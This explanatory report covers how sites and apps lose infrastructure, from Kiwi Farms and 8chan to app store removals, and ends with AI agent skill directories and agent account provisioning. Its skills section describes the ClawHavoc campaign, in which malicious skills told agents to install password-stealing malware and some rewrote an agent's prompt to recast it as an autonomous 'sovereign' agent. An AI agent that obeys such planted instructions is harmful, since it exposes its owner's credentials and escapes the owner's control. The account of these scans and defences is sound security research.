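A DDoS attack uses many computers, often hijacked ones, to send a site more traffic than it can handle. Some attacks fill the site's connection. If 10,000 machines each send one megabit per second to a server with a one-gigabit connection, they send ten times as much data as the connection can carry. About nine-tenths of it never gets through, including most requests from real visitors. Other attacks send much less data but request pages that take the server a lot of work to produce, such as search results.

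A protection company defends a site in four steps:

1. The owner points the domain name at the company's addresses instead of the server's.
2. Visitors and attackers then connect to the company, which spreads the traffic over data centres in many countries.
3. The company answers many requests from stored copies of the pages, and tests suspicious visitors, for instance by making their browsers solve a puzzle.
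4. It passes the remaining requests to the real server and keeps that server's address secret, because attackers who know the address can bypass the filter.

Cloudflare deletes nothing when it withdraws its protection from a site. It never hosted Kiwi Farms, but its withdrawal left the forum vulnerable to attack, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Someone still has to launch an attack, but the owners of a hated site can expect one within hours. Services that sell attacks charge as little as $10, while a network that can absorb a large attack costs far more than most site owners could pay.

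A site owner can filter attack traffic without a protection company. One method, called proof of work, makes each visitor's computer do a calculation before it receives a page. If the calculation takes half a second, a reader hardly notices, but an attacker requesting 10,000 pages a second would need about 5,000 processors running constantly. Proof of work can't stop an attack that fills the site's connection, because the junk traffic uses up the capacity before the server can require a calculation. The owner then needs a much larger connection or a carrier willing to discard the junk traffic before it reaches the site.

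### 8chan in 2019

In August 2019, a gunman killed more than 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He appeared to have posted a statement beforehand on 8chan, a message board with almost no moderation. Attacks earlier that year on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and a synagogue in Poway, California, had similar links to the board. Cloudflare told 8chan that its protection would end at midnight.

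Prince predicted in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that the board would soon return, as the neo-Nazi Daily Stormer had after Cloudflare dropped it in 2017. He wrote that Cloudflare had "solved our own problem", but not the internet's. 8chan warned its users of 24 to 48 hours of downtime, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For 'Cesspool Of Hate' 8Chan After El Paso Shooting*.

8chan was offline for about three months. It moved to a protection service owned by Epik, the registrar that had taken on Gab, but that service rented its machines from Voxility, a larger company that cut the service off almost immediately. The board returned in November 2019 as 8kun. Its host that year was VanwaTech, a small company in Vancouver, Washington, that has repeatedly taken on sites other companies had dropped (OPB (2022)). The cutoffs may not explain the whole delay, since 8chan's owner, Jim Watkins,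 told a congressional committee in September that he was keeping the board offline voluntarily.

### Kiwi Farms loses its providers

Joshua Moon, a former 8chan administrator known online as Null, launched Kiwi Farms in 2013. Its members collect and publish personal information about people they dislike, many of them transgender or disabled, and some harass them. News reports have linked the forum's harassment to three suicides. In August 2022, someone sent emails threatening violence in the name of Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer whom members had targeted. Police arrested Sorrenti and later cleared her. She then started a campaign on Twitter to get Cloudflare to drop the forum.

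Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre had already been collecting the forum's posts, and their study is the best available measurement of a cutoff by infrastructure companies. They used 10.1 million posts, about 525,000 messages from two related Telegram channels, 11,076 campaign tweets, and estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of visits to the forum's six main domains between July and December 2022. They tested Similarweb's method against 19 million traffic records of their own. The estimates and the records rose and fell together fairly closely (a correlation of 0.83), so the estimates are better for trends than for exact numbers.

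Kiwi Farms had lost card payments and PayPal in 2016, and its activity had not fallen. Members write the posts for nothing, so the forum needs money mainly for servers. The cutoffs of 2022 affected whether members could reach it:

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | A large DDoS attack | Posts fell about 35%, then recovered the next day |
| 26 August | An internet provider discarded its traffic | Two days of silence |
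| 3 September | Cloudflare withdrew | Posts fell about 20%; the forum continued at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian protection company, withdrew | The Russian address failed and activity fell sharply |
| 18–27 September | Every address was down, including the one on Tor | No posts for more than a week |
| 23–30 October | Zayo, a large carrier, blocked it | Another week of silence |
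| 22 December | A provider discarded its traffic again | Activity fell about 70% |

Moon had registered the Russian domain name in advance, Fortune (2022) reported. He activated DDoS-Guard's protection the day after Cloudflare dropped the forum, according to TechRadar's *Kiwi Farms dropped by second web hosting provider*. DDoS-Guard dropped the forum a day later. hCaptcha, which supplies puzzles that distinguish people from bots, and DiamWall, another protection company, also dropped it. DiamWall opposed dropping customers under public pressure, but made an exception because it found the forum's content "revolting".

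Kiwi Farms was losing domain names at the same time. Its .top name went down on 6 September and its Icelandic name later, and readers moved from one surviving address to the next. VanwaTech, whose chief executive, Nick Lim, called it a neutral provider, then took the forum on. Some of VanwaTech's other customers, including 8kun and the Daily Stormer, then had outages too. A provider that accepts a heavily attacked site can put its existing customers at risk, which gives small companies a reason to refuse even when they don't object to the content.

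The campaign also brought the forum new visitors, an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. On 4 September, searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold and visits rose by about half, but the surge lasted only a few days.

### When network carriers refuse

The second week-long outage happened because a carrier refused to carry the forum's traffic. Each network announces to its neighbours which numerical addresses they can reach through it, and they pass this on. A carrier can ignore a network's announcement, or accept traffic for that network and discard it, which engineers call blackholing. A new domain name doesn't help, because it leads to the same unreachable machines.

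Fewer than twenty carriers, known as Tier-1 carriers, can reach every other network without paying for the connection. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, explains that a site becomes inaccessible to most of the internet if all of them refuse to carry its traffic. If only one refuses, users whose internet provider relies on that carrier alone lose access, while others can usually reach the site by another route.

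In December 2022, Moon accused Lumen, GTT, Arelion, Zayo and Voxility of rejecting or discarding the forum's traffic. He asked members who were customers of these companies to complain, and claimed on 14 January 2023 that no Tier-1 carrier was still blocking the forum. Moon had an interest in announcing a victory, but the Cambridge data also show the forum running steadily after 30 October, apart from the drop in December.

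Carriers seldom explain decisions to block traffic to a network, and their customers may not learn of them. Yen would require carriers to disclose when and why they do this and to follow basic due process. He argues that otherwise the decision may depend on who complains loudest, which could be a forum's members as easily as its victims.

### How much activity the forum lost

By the end of 2022, the forum had about half as many posts, threads, active users and visits as before. The researchers tested whether the drop was real by comparing the days before 3 September with those after it. If one day is picked at random from each period, the earlier day has more posts about 19 times in 20.

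They also divided the members into a core of 5,159 accounts, which had written about 80% of the posts before the cutoff, and 52,430 casual accounts. After the cutoff, 49% of the core and 13% of the casual members posted again. These figures overstate how many members left because of the cutoffs, since the 57,589 accounts in the two groups appear to be nearly everyone who had posted since the forum opened in 2013. Someone who wrote three posts in 2015 and never came back counts as a casual member who left. The halving of daily activity is better evidence because it compares the same measure before and after the cutoff.

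Most of the halving came from people leaving. Downtime alone doesn't account for it, since the forum was completely silent for about 16 of the 120 days from 3 September to the end of the year, or 13%. Members who stayed posted nearly as often as before, with core members posting about three times a day, down from 3.5. Some 1,500 newcomers arrived, far fewer than the number who left.

The researchers also tracked Lolcow Farm, a rival forum. Its activity didn't change significantly, which suggests that few members had moved there and makes a general loss of interest in such forums an unlikely explanation. Most of the displaced activity moved to Kiwi Farms' own Telegram channels. At times in October and November 2022, the forum and the channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the cutoffs. Users went back to the forum once it reopened.

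Hackers broke into the forum in September 2022, which could also have driven members away. Moon told members to assume that their email addresses, passwords and internet addresses had leaked. Such a leak gives people who harass others anonymously good reason to stop posting. The data can't separate the effect of the hack from the effect of losing Cloudflare.

No one knows whether the halving reduced harassment, because the researchers had no police reports or victims' complaints to count. Losing many casual members would help a lot if harassing a person takes a crowd, but less if a few dedicated members do most of it, since they were the most likely to stay. An automated scoring tool rated newcomers' posts two to two and a half times as toxic as usual for about two weeks, after which they fell to the level of older members' posts.

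### Whether the owner had to be stopped

The Cambridge researchers conclude that cutting off a site's services is unlikely to be very effective against a dispersed community unless the site's maintainers are also arrested, sued or otherwise deterred. They consider the Kiwi Farms campaign a failure if it aimed to close the forum, but allow that halving the forum's activity might be a success if the campaign aimed only to hurt it.

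The evidence for this conclusion is strongest on the owner's role. Moon tried three protection companies and several hosts, moved the forum to his own company, 1776 Solutions, and wrote his own filter. He posted 107 announcements telling members where to find the forum. Without his skill and persistence, the forum might have ended with the first week of complete silence.

Meanwhile the campaign faded. Its tweets peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August, fell below 100 a day within a few weeks and almost stopped two weeks after that. When the forum went down, Sorrenti declared it dead and moved on to other work. Tweets did not surge again when it returned on 27 September. By contrast, the software company that McCoy and colleagues studied complained about each new merchant account that pirates opened. Nobody pursued Kiwi Farms' new hosts and carriers in this way, so the case doesn't show what a campaign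 as persistent as Moon could have achieved.

Stopping a site's maintainer isn't always enough either. American authorities shut down RaidForums, a marketplace for stolen data, in 2022, and BreachForums took its place. They arrested the founder of BreachForums in March 2023, but a former administrator and a hacking group reopened it, and it had about 324,000 users in August 2025. An arrest works best where nobody else can or will run the site. This may be true of Kiwi Farms, but Moon has publicly condemned the crimes that members commit, such as making false reports that send armed police to a victim's home, so prosecutors may have no case against him.

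### Cloudflare's policy and the case against judging content

In 2019, Prince said that Cloudflare would tolerate content it found reprehensible, but not platforms that had directly inspired tragic events and were "lawless by design". He was uncomfortable even with this limit. He thought the rule of law requires policies to be transparent and consistent, which is hard for a company that visitors never see. He denied that the First Amendment was the reason for his reluctance, and pointed out that more than half of Cloudflare's revenue came from outside the United States.

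On 31 August 2022, during the Kiwi Farms campaign, Cloudflare published a policy that set stricter limits on when it would withdraw its security services. It accepted a duty to restrict material it hosts, but compared its security services to a utility such as a telephone company. It had concluded from the Daily Stormer and 8chan cases that it should not have the power to withdraw those services over content, and that legislators should decide any restrictions. It also reported that, after those two cases, authoritarian governments had asked it to drop human rights groups, often quoting its own reasons.

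Cloudflare broke this policy three days later by blocking Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Prince called the decision "dangerous" and said that specific threats on the forum had escalated over the previous 48 hours. Cloudflare had contacted police in several countries, but thought they couldn't act fast enough. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Prince denied the company had acted directly because of the campaign. But he said the growing campaign had made the forum's members more aggressive, so by his own account it contributed indirectly.

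Cloudflare's most distinctive objection, which Prince had already raised over the Daily Stormer, is that refusing to protect a site takes it offline only if somebody then commits a crime by attacking it. Cloudflare argued that illegal attacks are the wrong response even to illegal content. A site that lost its protection by court order would be just as exposed to these attacks, so the objection applies whether a court or the company decides to remove protection.

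Prince's other objection, that a private company lacks the political legitimacy to judge content, applies to registrars and payment companies too. Supporters of a cutoff can reply that Cloudflare is free to choose its customers and that police were too slow, and Cloudflare had made both arguments itself by the time it dropped the forum. Consistency remains a problem, because Cloudflare protected millions of sites and in five years had dropped three in highly public decisions, each after a death or a threat in the news. Other customers could learn little from those decisions about where the limit was.

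Having few competitors can also make a provider more cautious. HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, issues certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. In May 2023, it announced that it would revoke the certificates for Kiwi Farms' Tor address because of harassment linked to suicides, and gave the forum three days to find another authority. HARICA's support staff received threats and one polite message pointing out that only two authorities in the world issued certificates for Tor addresses. The next day, HARICA postponed the decision to wait for a police investigation, and gave the difficulty of getting round the cutoff as a reason not to go ahead.

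### Kiwi Farms in 2025 and 2026

Kiwi Farms was still running in December 2025, on the ordinary web and Tor, according to Yen. He traced its recovery through Moon's public posts. In October 2022, Moon reported rebuilding everything from scratch, with servers in several countries and separate machines to relay visitors' traffic. In March 2023, he first mentioned KiwiFlare, his own proof-of-work filter. He also bought servers so that no hosting company could shut down the whole forum.

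Moon had replaced Cloudflare with DDoS-Guard in a day, but the new system, which nobody could withdraw, took most of a year to become reliable. The forum ran mainly on Tor from May to July 2023, and the Cambridge researchers found its next ordinary address, under Poland's .pl, unstable. In the meantime, Moon still needed willing companies. The Daily Dot's *Epik, the far-right's favorite hosting service, is now keeping Kiwi Farms alive* credits VanwaTech and Epik with keeping the forum online for several months after the campaign.

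On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare made X, ChatGPT and many other services unreachable for several hours. Kiwi Farms stayed up, and Moon boasted about it. Yen treats this as a sign that the cutoff pushed the forum to become more resilient, though he calls its new system fragile in other ways. The forum's staying up is weak evidence on its own, because the outage wouldn't have taken down any site that didn't use Cloudflare. Yen accepts that most site owners couldn't do what Moon did, and recommends combining infrastructure cutoffs with financial measures and prosecutions. Financial measures look unpromising against Kiwi Farms, which lost card payments in 2016 and kept growing.

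There appear to be no published counts of posts or visits for 2025 or 2026 that can be compared with the 2022 measurements, so it is unclear whether the forum has regained its old size. The Cambridge researchers wrote that after later attacks the forum had at some point returned to its activity level "before the interruption", which could mean the level before September 2022 or only the level before those attacks.

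Lawsuits and regulators have since pressured the forum and companies that help it. Liz Fong-Jones, a software engineer whom its members had targeted, sued Flow Chemical, an Australian company that she said was helping to keep the forum online. The company didn't defend the case, and in October 2023 a court ordered it and its director to pay her A$445,000. Such a judgment gives small companies a financial reason to refuse the forum, but it is weak evidence of who would win a contested case.

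Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, accused Kiwi Farms and another American message board, 4chan, of ignoring its demands for information under the Online Safety Act. Kiwi Farms, run by a West Virginia company, had first tried to settle the matter by blocking British users, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025. The two forums sued Ofcom in Washington, and on 15 September 2026 a judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. He thought Ofcom would probably have to enforce any British judgment in the United States, where the forums could then defend themselves, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*.

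Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might eventually have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, took this as an admission of defeat, but he is the forums' lawyer and Dawes was speaking only about fines. The Act also lets Ofcom ask a British court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop serving a site, and those companies can't ignore British courts because they do business in Britain.

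The Cambridge researchers considered this kind of power while it was still before Parliament and doubted that it would match what companies did voluntarily in 2022. A regulator would have to assess the effect of each order before seeking the next, so a step that took those companies hours could take months. Moon replaced Cloudflare in one day and recovered from the first complete outage in nine days.

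## App stores: what removal stops and what it leaves running

Kiwi Farms needed other companies to carry and filter its traffic whenever it was online. A phone app needs its store mainly for installs and updates, so people who already have a removed app can usually keep using it.

### From review to remote disabling

Apple and Google can intervene at several points, and only the last two in this table can directly stop copies that people have already installed:

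| Action | What the company does | Effect on installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Rejects a new app or a new version | None; people keep the version they have |
| Removal from the listing | Ends new downloads | They keep working |
| Refusal of updates | Blocks the developer's new versions | They work until the app's server or the phone requires a newer version |
| Revocation of a signing certificate | Withdraws the approval that a phone checks before it runs a program | Some iPhone apps from outside the App Store stop opening |
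| Remote disabling | Has phones block or delete the app | They stop |

Removing an app from the store also reduces its number of users over time. When US law forced Apple to remove a group of Chinese-owned apps in January 2025, Apple explained the effects in a support document that iClarified (2026) reprinted. Installed copies would stay, but people couldn't download the apps again after deleting them, restore them on a new phone, or make purchases or start subscriptions inside them. If people replace their phones every three years on average, such an app loses about a third of its copies each year even if nobody deletes it.

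Refusing updates can work much faster if the app changes often. In August 2020, Apple removed the game Fortnite because its maker, Epic Games, had added its own payment system to avoid Apple's commission. Installed copies still opened, but Epic couldn't send them the new season that began two weeks later, and iPhone players could no longer play with people on other devices. Epic told the court that daily use on Apple's mobile devices had fallen by more than 60%, though it had reason to stress its losses because it was asking the judge to reverse the removal.

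Apple can stop some installed iPhone apps by revoking a certificate, because iPhones run only programs with a digital signature that traces back to Apple. Apple signs App Store apps itself, so revoking a developer's certificate doesn't stop copies from the store, but it does stop apps that a company signs and gives directly to its staff. In January 2019, Apple found that Facebook had used its staff certificate to give members of the public, some of them teenagers, an app that collected data about their phone use. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's internal apps stopped opening for about a day.

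Android developers sign apps with their own keys, which phones use to check that an update comes from the same developer as the original, so Google has no certificate to revoke. It relies instead on Play Protect, a scanner that can disable or delete harmful apps. In March 2011, Google remotely deleted more than 50 malicious apps that had reached about 260,000 phones. There is no sign that Apple or Google used remote disabling in any of the political and regulatory disputes described below.

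### Installing from outside the store

In most countries, the App Store is the only practical source of iPhone apps for the general public. Someone with a free developer account can sign an app for their own phone, but it stops opening after seven days unless they sign it again. Android has long let people install apps from files they download from websites, which is called sideloading, or from rival stores such as F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps.

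In February 2025, while Apple and Google were still refusing to carry TikTok in their US app stores, TikTok offered its Android app on its own website. It had no equivalent for iPhone users.

### What happened to the apps' users

| App | Who removed it | What people could still use | Figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKmap.live, 2019 | Apple | The website and the Android app | None from before and after |
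| Parler, 2021 | Apple and Google | Nothing for about five weeks, because it also lost its host | Parler users became more active on rival networks |
| TikTok, US, 2025 | Apple and Google | Installed copies and the website, after a 14-hour shutdown | About 90% of normal traffic by late January |
| DeepSeek, Italy and South Korea, 2025 | Its app left both stores | Installed copies and the website | About 1.2 million weekly users in South Korea before removal |
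| ICEBlock, 2025 | Apple | Installed copies | Over 1 million users before removal, by its developer's count |

TikTok provides the best evidence of what removal does on its own, because its service was down for less than a day but the app was missing from the US stores for almost four weeks. The law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose its US distribution from 19 January 2025. TikTok went offline late on the 18th, and traffic from ByteDance's US network fell by as much as 95%, according to Cloudflare's *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* (2025). TikTok began restoring service about 14 hours later, after Donald Trump gave assurances, according to Cloudflare's *TikTok ban takes hold* (2025). Apple and Google did not restore the app to their stores until mid-February, when Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them that they would not be fined, according to EMARKETER's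 *TikTok’s return to app stores offers a brief reprieve*.

Lookups of TikTok's domain names fell 85% in the shutdown but were only about 10% below normal by the end of January, according to Cloudflare figures in PYMNTS's *TikTok Traffic Ramps Back Up as Creators Look Elsewhere*. Lookups are only an indirect measure of app use. Traffic from ByteDance's own network, which Cloudflare also measured, stayed around 80% below its earlier level. But Cloudflare suggested that ByteDance may have been using other solutions by then, so lookups are probably the better guide.

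The missing 10% is a rough upper limit on TikTok's loss from the stores' refusal in that period, since some users had left for RedNote, another Chinese app, during the shutdown. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that TikTok had 52 million US downloads in 2024. At that rate, TikTok missed about 3.6 million downloads during its 25 days off the stores, equal to 2% of its 170 million US users. It would have lost far more in a longer removal, as people changed phones. ByteDance's other apps, such as the video editor CapCut, now face a longer removal. iDrop News' *The Great ByteDance Blockade* reports that Apple began blocking them again because a 2026 deal put TikTok under US control but left them out.

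Google removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, from its app store on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple removed it the next day, when it was the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store. Amazon then stopped hosting Parler, which took it offline, so the case doesn't show what removal from the stores would have done alone. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data on 996 people to estimate that the shutdown raised a Parler user's chance of being active on another fringe network on a given day by about 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones. Users' total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, didn't fall.

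Apple readmitted Parler to its App Store in May 2021, after Parler agreed to hide posts in its iPhone app that its filter marked as hateful. iPhone users could still read those posts on Parler's website. A store can thus control what an app shows without controlling what the service publishes.

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The app disappeared from both stores in Italy on 29 January, the day after the data protection regulator asked how it used personal information. In South Korea, DeepSeek itself suspended downloads on 15 February at a regulator's recommendation and resumed them on 28 April. People there who already had the app could keep using it, so the regulator advised them to delete it or avoid entering personal information. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, the files needed to run them, so anyone with powerful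 enough computers can use the models without its app or website.

### Apps that officials wanted removed

HKmap.live, a map made by volunteers during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, showed where police were. Apple removed the app from its App Store that October, a day after the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper criticized the company for carrying it. Apple said that people had used it to ambush police. Protesters could still open the map in a browser, even on an iPhone, because it was also a web page.

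ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of US immigration agents, had no such fallback because it existed only on the iPhone (Daily Herald, 2025). Apple removed it in early October 2025, and Bondi said the government had demanded this. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, told users not to delete the app or reset their phones, because they couldn't get it back (The National, 2025). That December, installed copies still ran but could not update normally, according to Ars Technica's *ICEBlock lawsuit*. The removal may have hurt ICEBlock more than it would a game or a calculator, because its map depends on reports from other users. Aaron has published no count of active users since the removal, so the size of the loss is unknown.

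Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of immigration operations, at about the same time. Apple had approved the app in August without raising the rule it later used to remove it, according to La Nación's *Revés para Trump*. The developer sued the government. Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers* reports that in April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso called officials' public statements "thinly veiled threats". He relied on the Supreme Court's *Vullo* ruling on coercion by officials.

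On 13 November 2026, Alonso made his order permanent with the government's agreement, according to Singh's *Free speech nonprofit says US to end efforts to curb Facebook group*. The government may no longer press Apple to keep Eyes Up out of its store, but Apple doesn't have to restore it. Backpage won a similar victory against Sheriff Dart in 2015 but never got its card payments back. Eyes Up depended less on Apple because it still had a website and a listing on Google Play. Aaron's own lawsuit over ICEBlock is continuing in Washington, according to La Nación.

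In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores after people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualized images of women and children from photographs. The senators wanted the apps removed until the companies fixed the problem, and contrasted the stores' inaction with how quickly they had dropped ICEBlock. Apple and Google kept both apps. X restricted the image tool within about a week, but it was also facing investigations and blocks in several countries, so the senators' request can't fully explain the change. Removal wouldn't have closed Grok's website or deleted the app from phones.

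### The Digital Markets Act and the Epic rulings

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Apple and Google since March 2024, requires them to allow other app stores and direct downloads. iPhone users in the EU can now get apps from stores such as AltStore PAL. This weakens Apple's power to remove apps, but Apple still checks and signs every iPhone app, including those for rival stores, so it can still block them. In 2025 it withdrew permission for iTorrent, a file-sharing program that AltStore PAL offered, citing sanctions rules.

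Epic's lawsuits over Fortnite changed less for an app that both stores have rejected. In the Apple case, a judge ruled in April 2025 that Apple had defied her earlier order to let US developers direct customers to outside payment pages. That order reduces Apple's control over an app's income but doesn't require Apple to carry the app or allow rival stores. Fortnite returned to the US App Store in May 2025, nearly five years after its removal. In the Google case, a jury found in 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and the judge ordered it to distribute rival stores through Google Play. Epic and Google proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would make it easier to install stores that register with Google.

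### Google's developer verification

Google is extending its control to apps that people install from outside its Play Store. On 30 September 2026, it began enforcing a rule in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand that requires app developers to verify their identity and register their apps. From January 2027 the rule will apply worldwide, first to seven stores and then, over several months, to every way of installing an app, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). It covers certified phones, which come with Google's services. F-Droid estimates that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

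People can still install an unregistered app, but the official route takes a day, as Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s new Android sideloading rules are live*, describes:

1. The user turns on the phone's developer options and selects the one for apps from unverified developers.
2. The user confirms that nobody is pressuring them.
3. The phone restarts, which interrupts any scammer who is watching or giving instructions.
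4. The user waits 24 hours.
5. The user unlocks the setting with a PIN or fingerprint and allows such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The wait happens only once on each phone. Users can skip it by connecting the phone to a computer and using ADB, Google's tool for developers. Apps installed before the rule took effect keep working, but unregistered ones can't update unless the user has gone through the wait or uses ADB. Operating systems such as GrapheneOS, which people install in place of their phone's own, won't adopt the rule.

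Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, but so many of those installs come from Google Play that the figure is a poor guide to how the change will affect people who get apps elsewhere. In June, Google (2026) described the two groups separately, saying that registered apps account for nearly all installs from Google Play but only "a large majority" of the others.

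The rule may matter most to developers who want to stay anonymous, as the maker of HKmap.live did. From 2027, they would have to give Google identification or ask each user to go through the steps above. Students and hobbyists can skip the identity check, but their apps can be installed on only 50 devices. Once developers have registered, a government that wants an app off Android phones could press Google to cancel the registration, instead of having to pursue every store and website that offers the file.

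Google describes the rule as protection against malware and scams. Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reports that opponents have gathered more than 318,500 signatures on a petition. The opponents point out that the official route for unregistered apps runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change at any time without updating Android. Today's exceptions therefore depend on Google keeping them.

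### What removal does to an AI agent

Most AI agents run on servers, and the phone app only sends requests to them and displays the results. If Apple removed such an app, the model, the agent's accounts and any tasks under way would continue. The company behind the agent would lose new phone users and any subscriptions it sold through the store. Removal can also leave people unable to control an agent that is still running. For example, someone who had set an agent to buy and resell concert tickets might lose the app when changing phones, and the agent would keep buying tickets while they looked for another way to stop it.

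Apple and Google have more power over an agent that runs on the phone itself, reading the screen and tapping buttons in other apps. Such an agent needs permissions from the phone's operating system, so either company could block it in a system update. An agent on a laptop or a rented server doesn't need those permissions. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and direct through chat apps, so it has no app store listing to remove.

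### Skill directories for agents

Many AI agents have something like an app store for skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that show an agent how to do a task such as managing a calendar. Users of the agent OpenClaw get most of their skills from a directory called ClawHub. In early 2026, criminals filled ClawHub with malicious skills in a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc.

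The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, and a later scan found more than 824 among over 10,700, according to *ASTELD* (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another firm, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. These totals may include many copies of the same skill. *Technical Report* (2026), a separate scan that confirmed 76 malicious skills, counted each republished copy separately.

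The campaign used few accounts, and closing a single one would have removed more than half of its listings. But ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old, and GitHub accounts are free. An attacker who opens one every day always has another ready after the first week. Losing an account also costs the attacker no money, whereas a spam shop that lost its merchant account could forfeit its holdback. *Technical Report* describes attackers republishing skills under new names and new accounts, and omits some examples because they were still active.

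Removing a skill from the directory also leaves the copies that agents have already installed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86%) included instructions for the user or agent to install another program first. That program was the malware, and in ClawHavoc it stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Deleting the skill doesn't remove malware that is already installed, and the owner still has to change any stolen passwords.

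A few skills changed the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* describes two, moltbookagent and publish-dist, whose instructions redefined the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and whose helper script rewrote the agent's prompt, the standing instructions it follows. An owner who removed such a skill would also have to restore the original prompt.

Checking skills before publication would prevent some of this, and ClawHub now does it. In a reply of 16 May 2026, published in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), ClawHub said it scans skills automatically and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It was also considering reserving names that agents tend to guess, so that attackers couldn't register them.

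Scanning skills is harder than scanning ordinary software, because a skill can do harm through plain English instructions with no malicious code. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, one scanner, Snyk Agent Scan, caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills, though 93.2% of those it flagged were malicious. The researchers generated most of the test skills to cover many kinds of attack, so the scanner may do better on the fake installers that dominate ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which studies cases where three scanners disagree, argues that a scanner has to consider what a skill is for and where it sends data, as well as its code.

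Verifying publishers' identities, as Google now does on Android, would make it harder to replace a closed account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* found that no skill directory did this. But even a strict directory can't control every source. A skill is mostly text, so an agent's owner can copy one from any website, and an agent with web access may be able to fetch one itself.

Apple and Google can stop installed copies of an app from running because a phone's operating system can refuse to run any app, wherever it came from. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can similarly block a plug-in the next time the agent tries to use it. OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine. Its developers could have it check installed skills against a list of banned ones each time it starts, but because the program is open source, the owner or malware already on the computer could remove the check.

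## How AI agents get accounts, money and domain names, and what can be revoked

An agent running on its owner's machine can ignore a list of banned skills, but it can't rent a server, buy a domain name or order groceries unless a company accepts it as a customer. Until recently a person had to fill in the sign-up form, enter card details and copy an access key, the long password that software sends with each request. Companies now let agents do most of this themselves, so stopping an agent can mean withdrawing several credentials at several companies.

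### Opening an account without a sign-up page

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a protocol, a shared set of rules for software, that lets an agent start with no Cloudflare account and finish with a working website at an address it has bought. Owners use it through Stripe Projects, a tool that runs on typed commands. Cloudflare (2026) describes the process:

1. The owner signs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build.
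2. The agent requests a catalogue of services and picks what it needs, such as Cloudflare's domain registration.
3. Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the identity of the signed-in owner.
4. Cloudflare opens an account for the owner and returns an access key that the agent can use. If the owner's email address already has an account, the owner has to grant the agent access to it.
5. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, a limited and revocable stand-in for the owner's card number. The agent never receives the card number.
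6. The agent registers the domain name, starts any paid subscription and publishes the site.

Other companies have joined, and Stripe's documentation lists more than 60 providers of hosting, databases, email, phone services and access to AI models. According to Cloudflare, any platform whose users sign in can take Stripe's place in the process.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the project. Cloudflare also says a person must accept its terms. But Stripe documents two settings for scripts and agents, one that accepts a provider's terms without asking and one that answers confirmation prompts automatically. With both on, an owner might only have to sign in and add a card.

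Each account is tied to its owner's identity. Stripe may give the provider the owner's name, email address and Stripe account number, but the agent has no identity of its own, so a provider can't easily tell whether one agent or five are using an account. Under Stripe's (2026) terms for the service, owners are responsible for everything their agents buy, including purchases that exceed the agent's authority or result from bugs or hallucinations. Owners are also "solely responsible" for ending their agents' authority. The provider is the seller, so disputes are between the provider and the owner.

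An agent can make an expensive or irreversible mistake even when it has all the required approvals. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that, in the launch demonstration, the owner asked for superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. It also cites the developer Patrick Hughes, who warned that purchases such as domains and subscriptions "do not unwind".

### How much an agent can spend

Cloudflare says Stripe sets a default limit of $100 a month on what an agent can spend with any one provider, but this figure may not hold everywhere. Stripe's documentation on the limits gives no default and uses $100 only as an example. Kernel, which provides web browsers for agents, tells customers that the default is often $50. Its Start-Up plan costs $200 a month, and it warns that charges above the limit will fail.

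The limit applies to each provider separately, so in Stripe's example, an owner who sets a $100 limit and uses three providers can be charged $300. An agent that spent $100 with each of 60 providers would cost its owner $6,000 in a month. To cap the total, the owner has to set individual provider limits that add up to the budget. Stripe added these individual limits and a combined view of spending after the launch.

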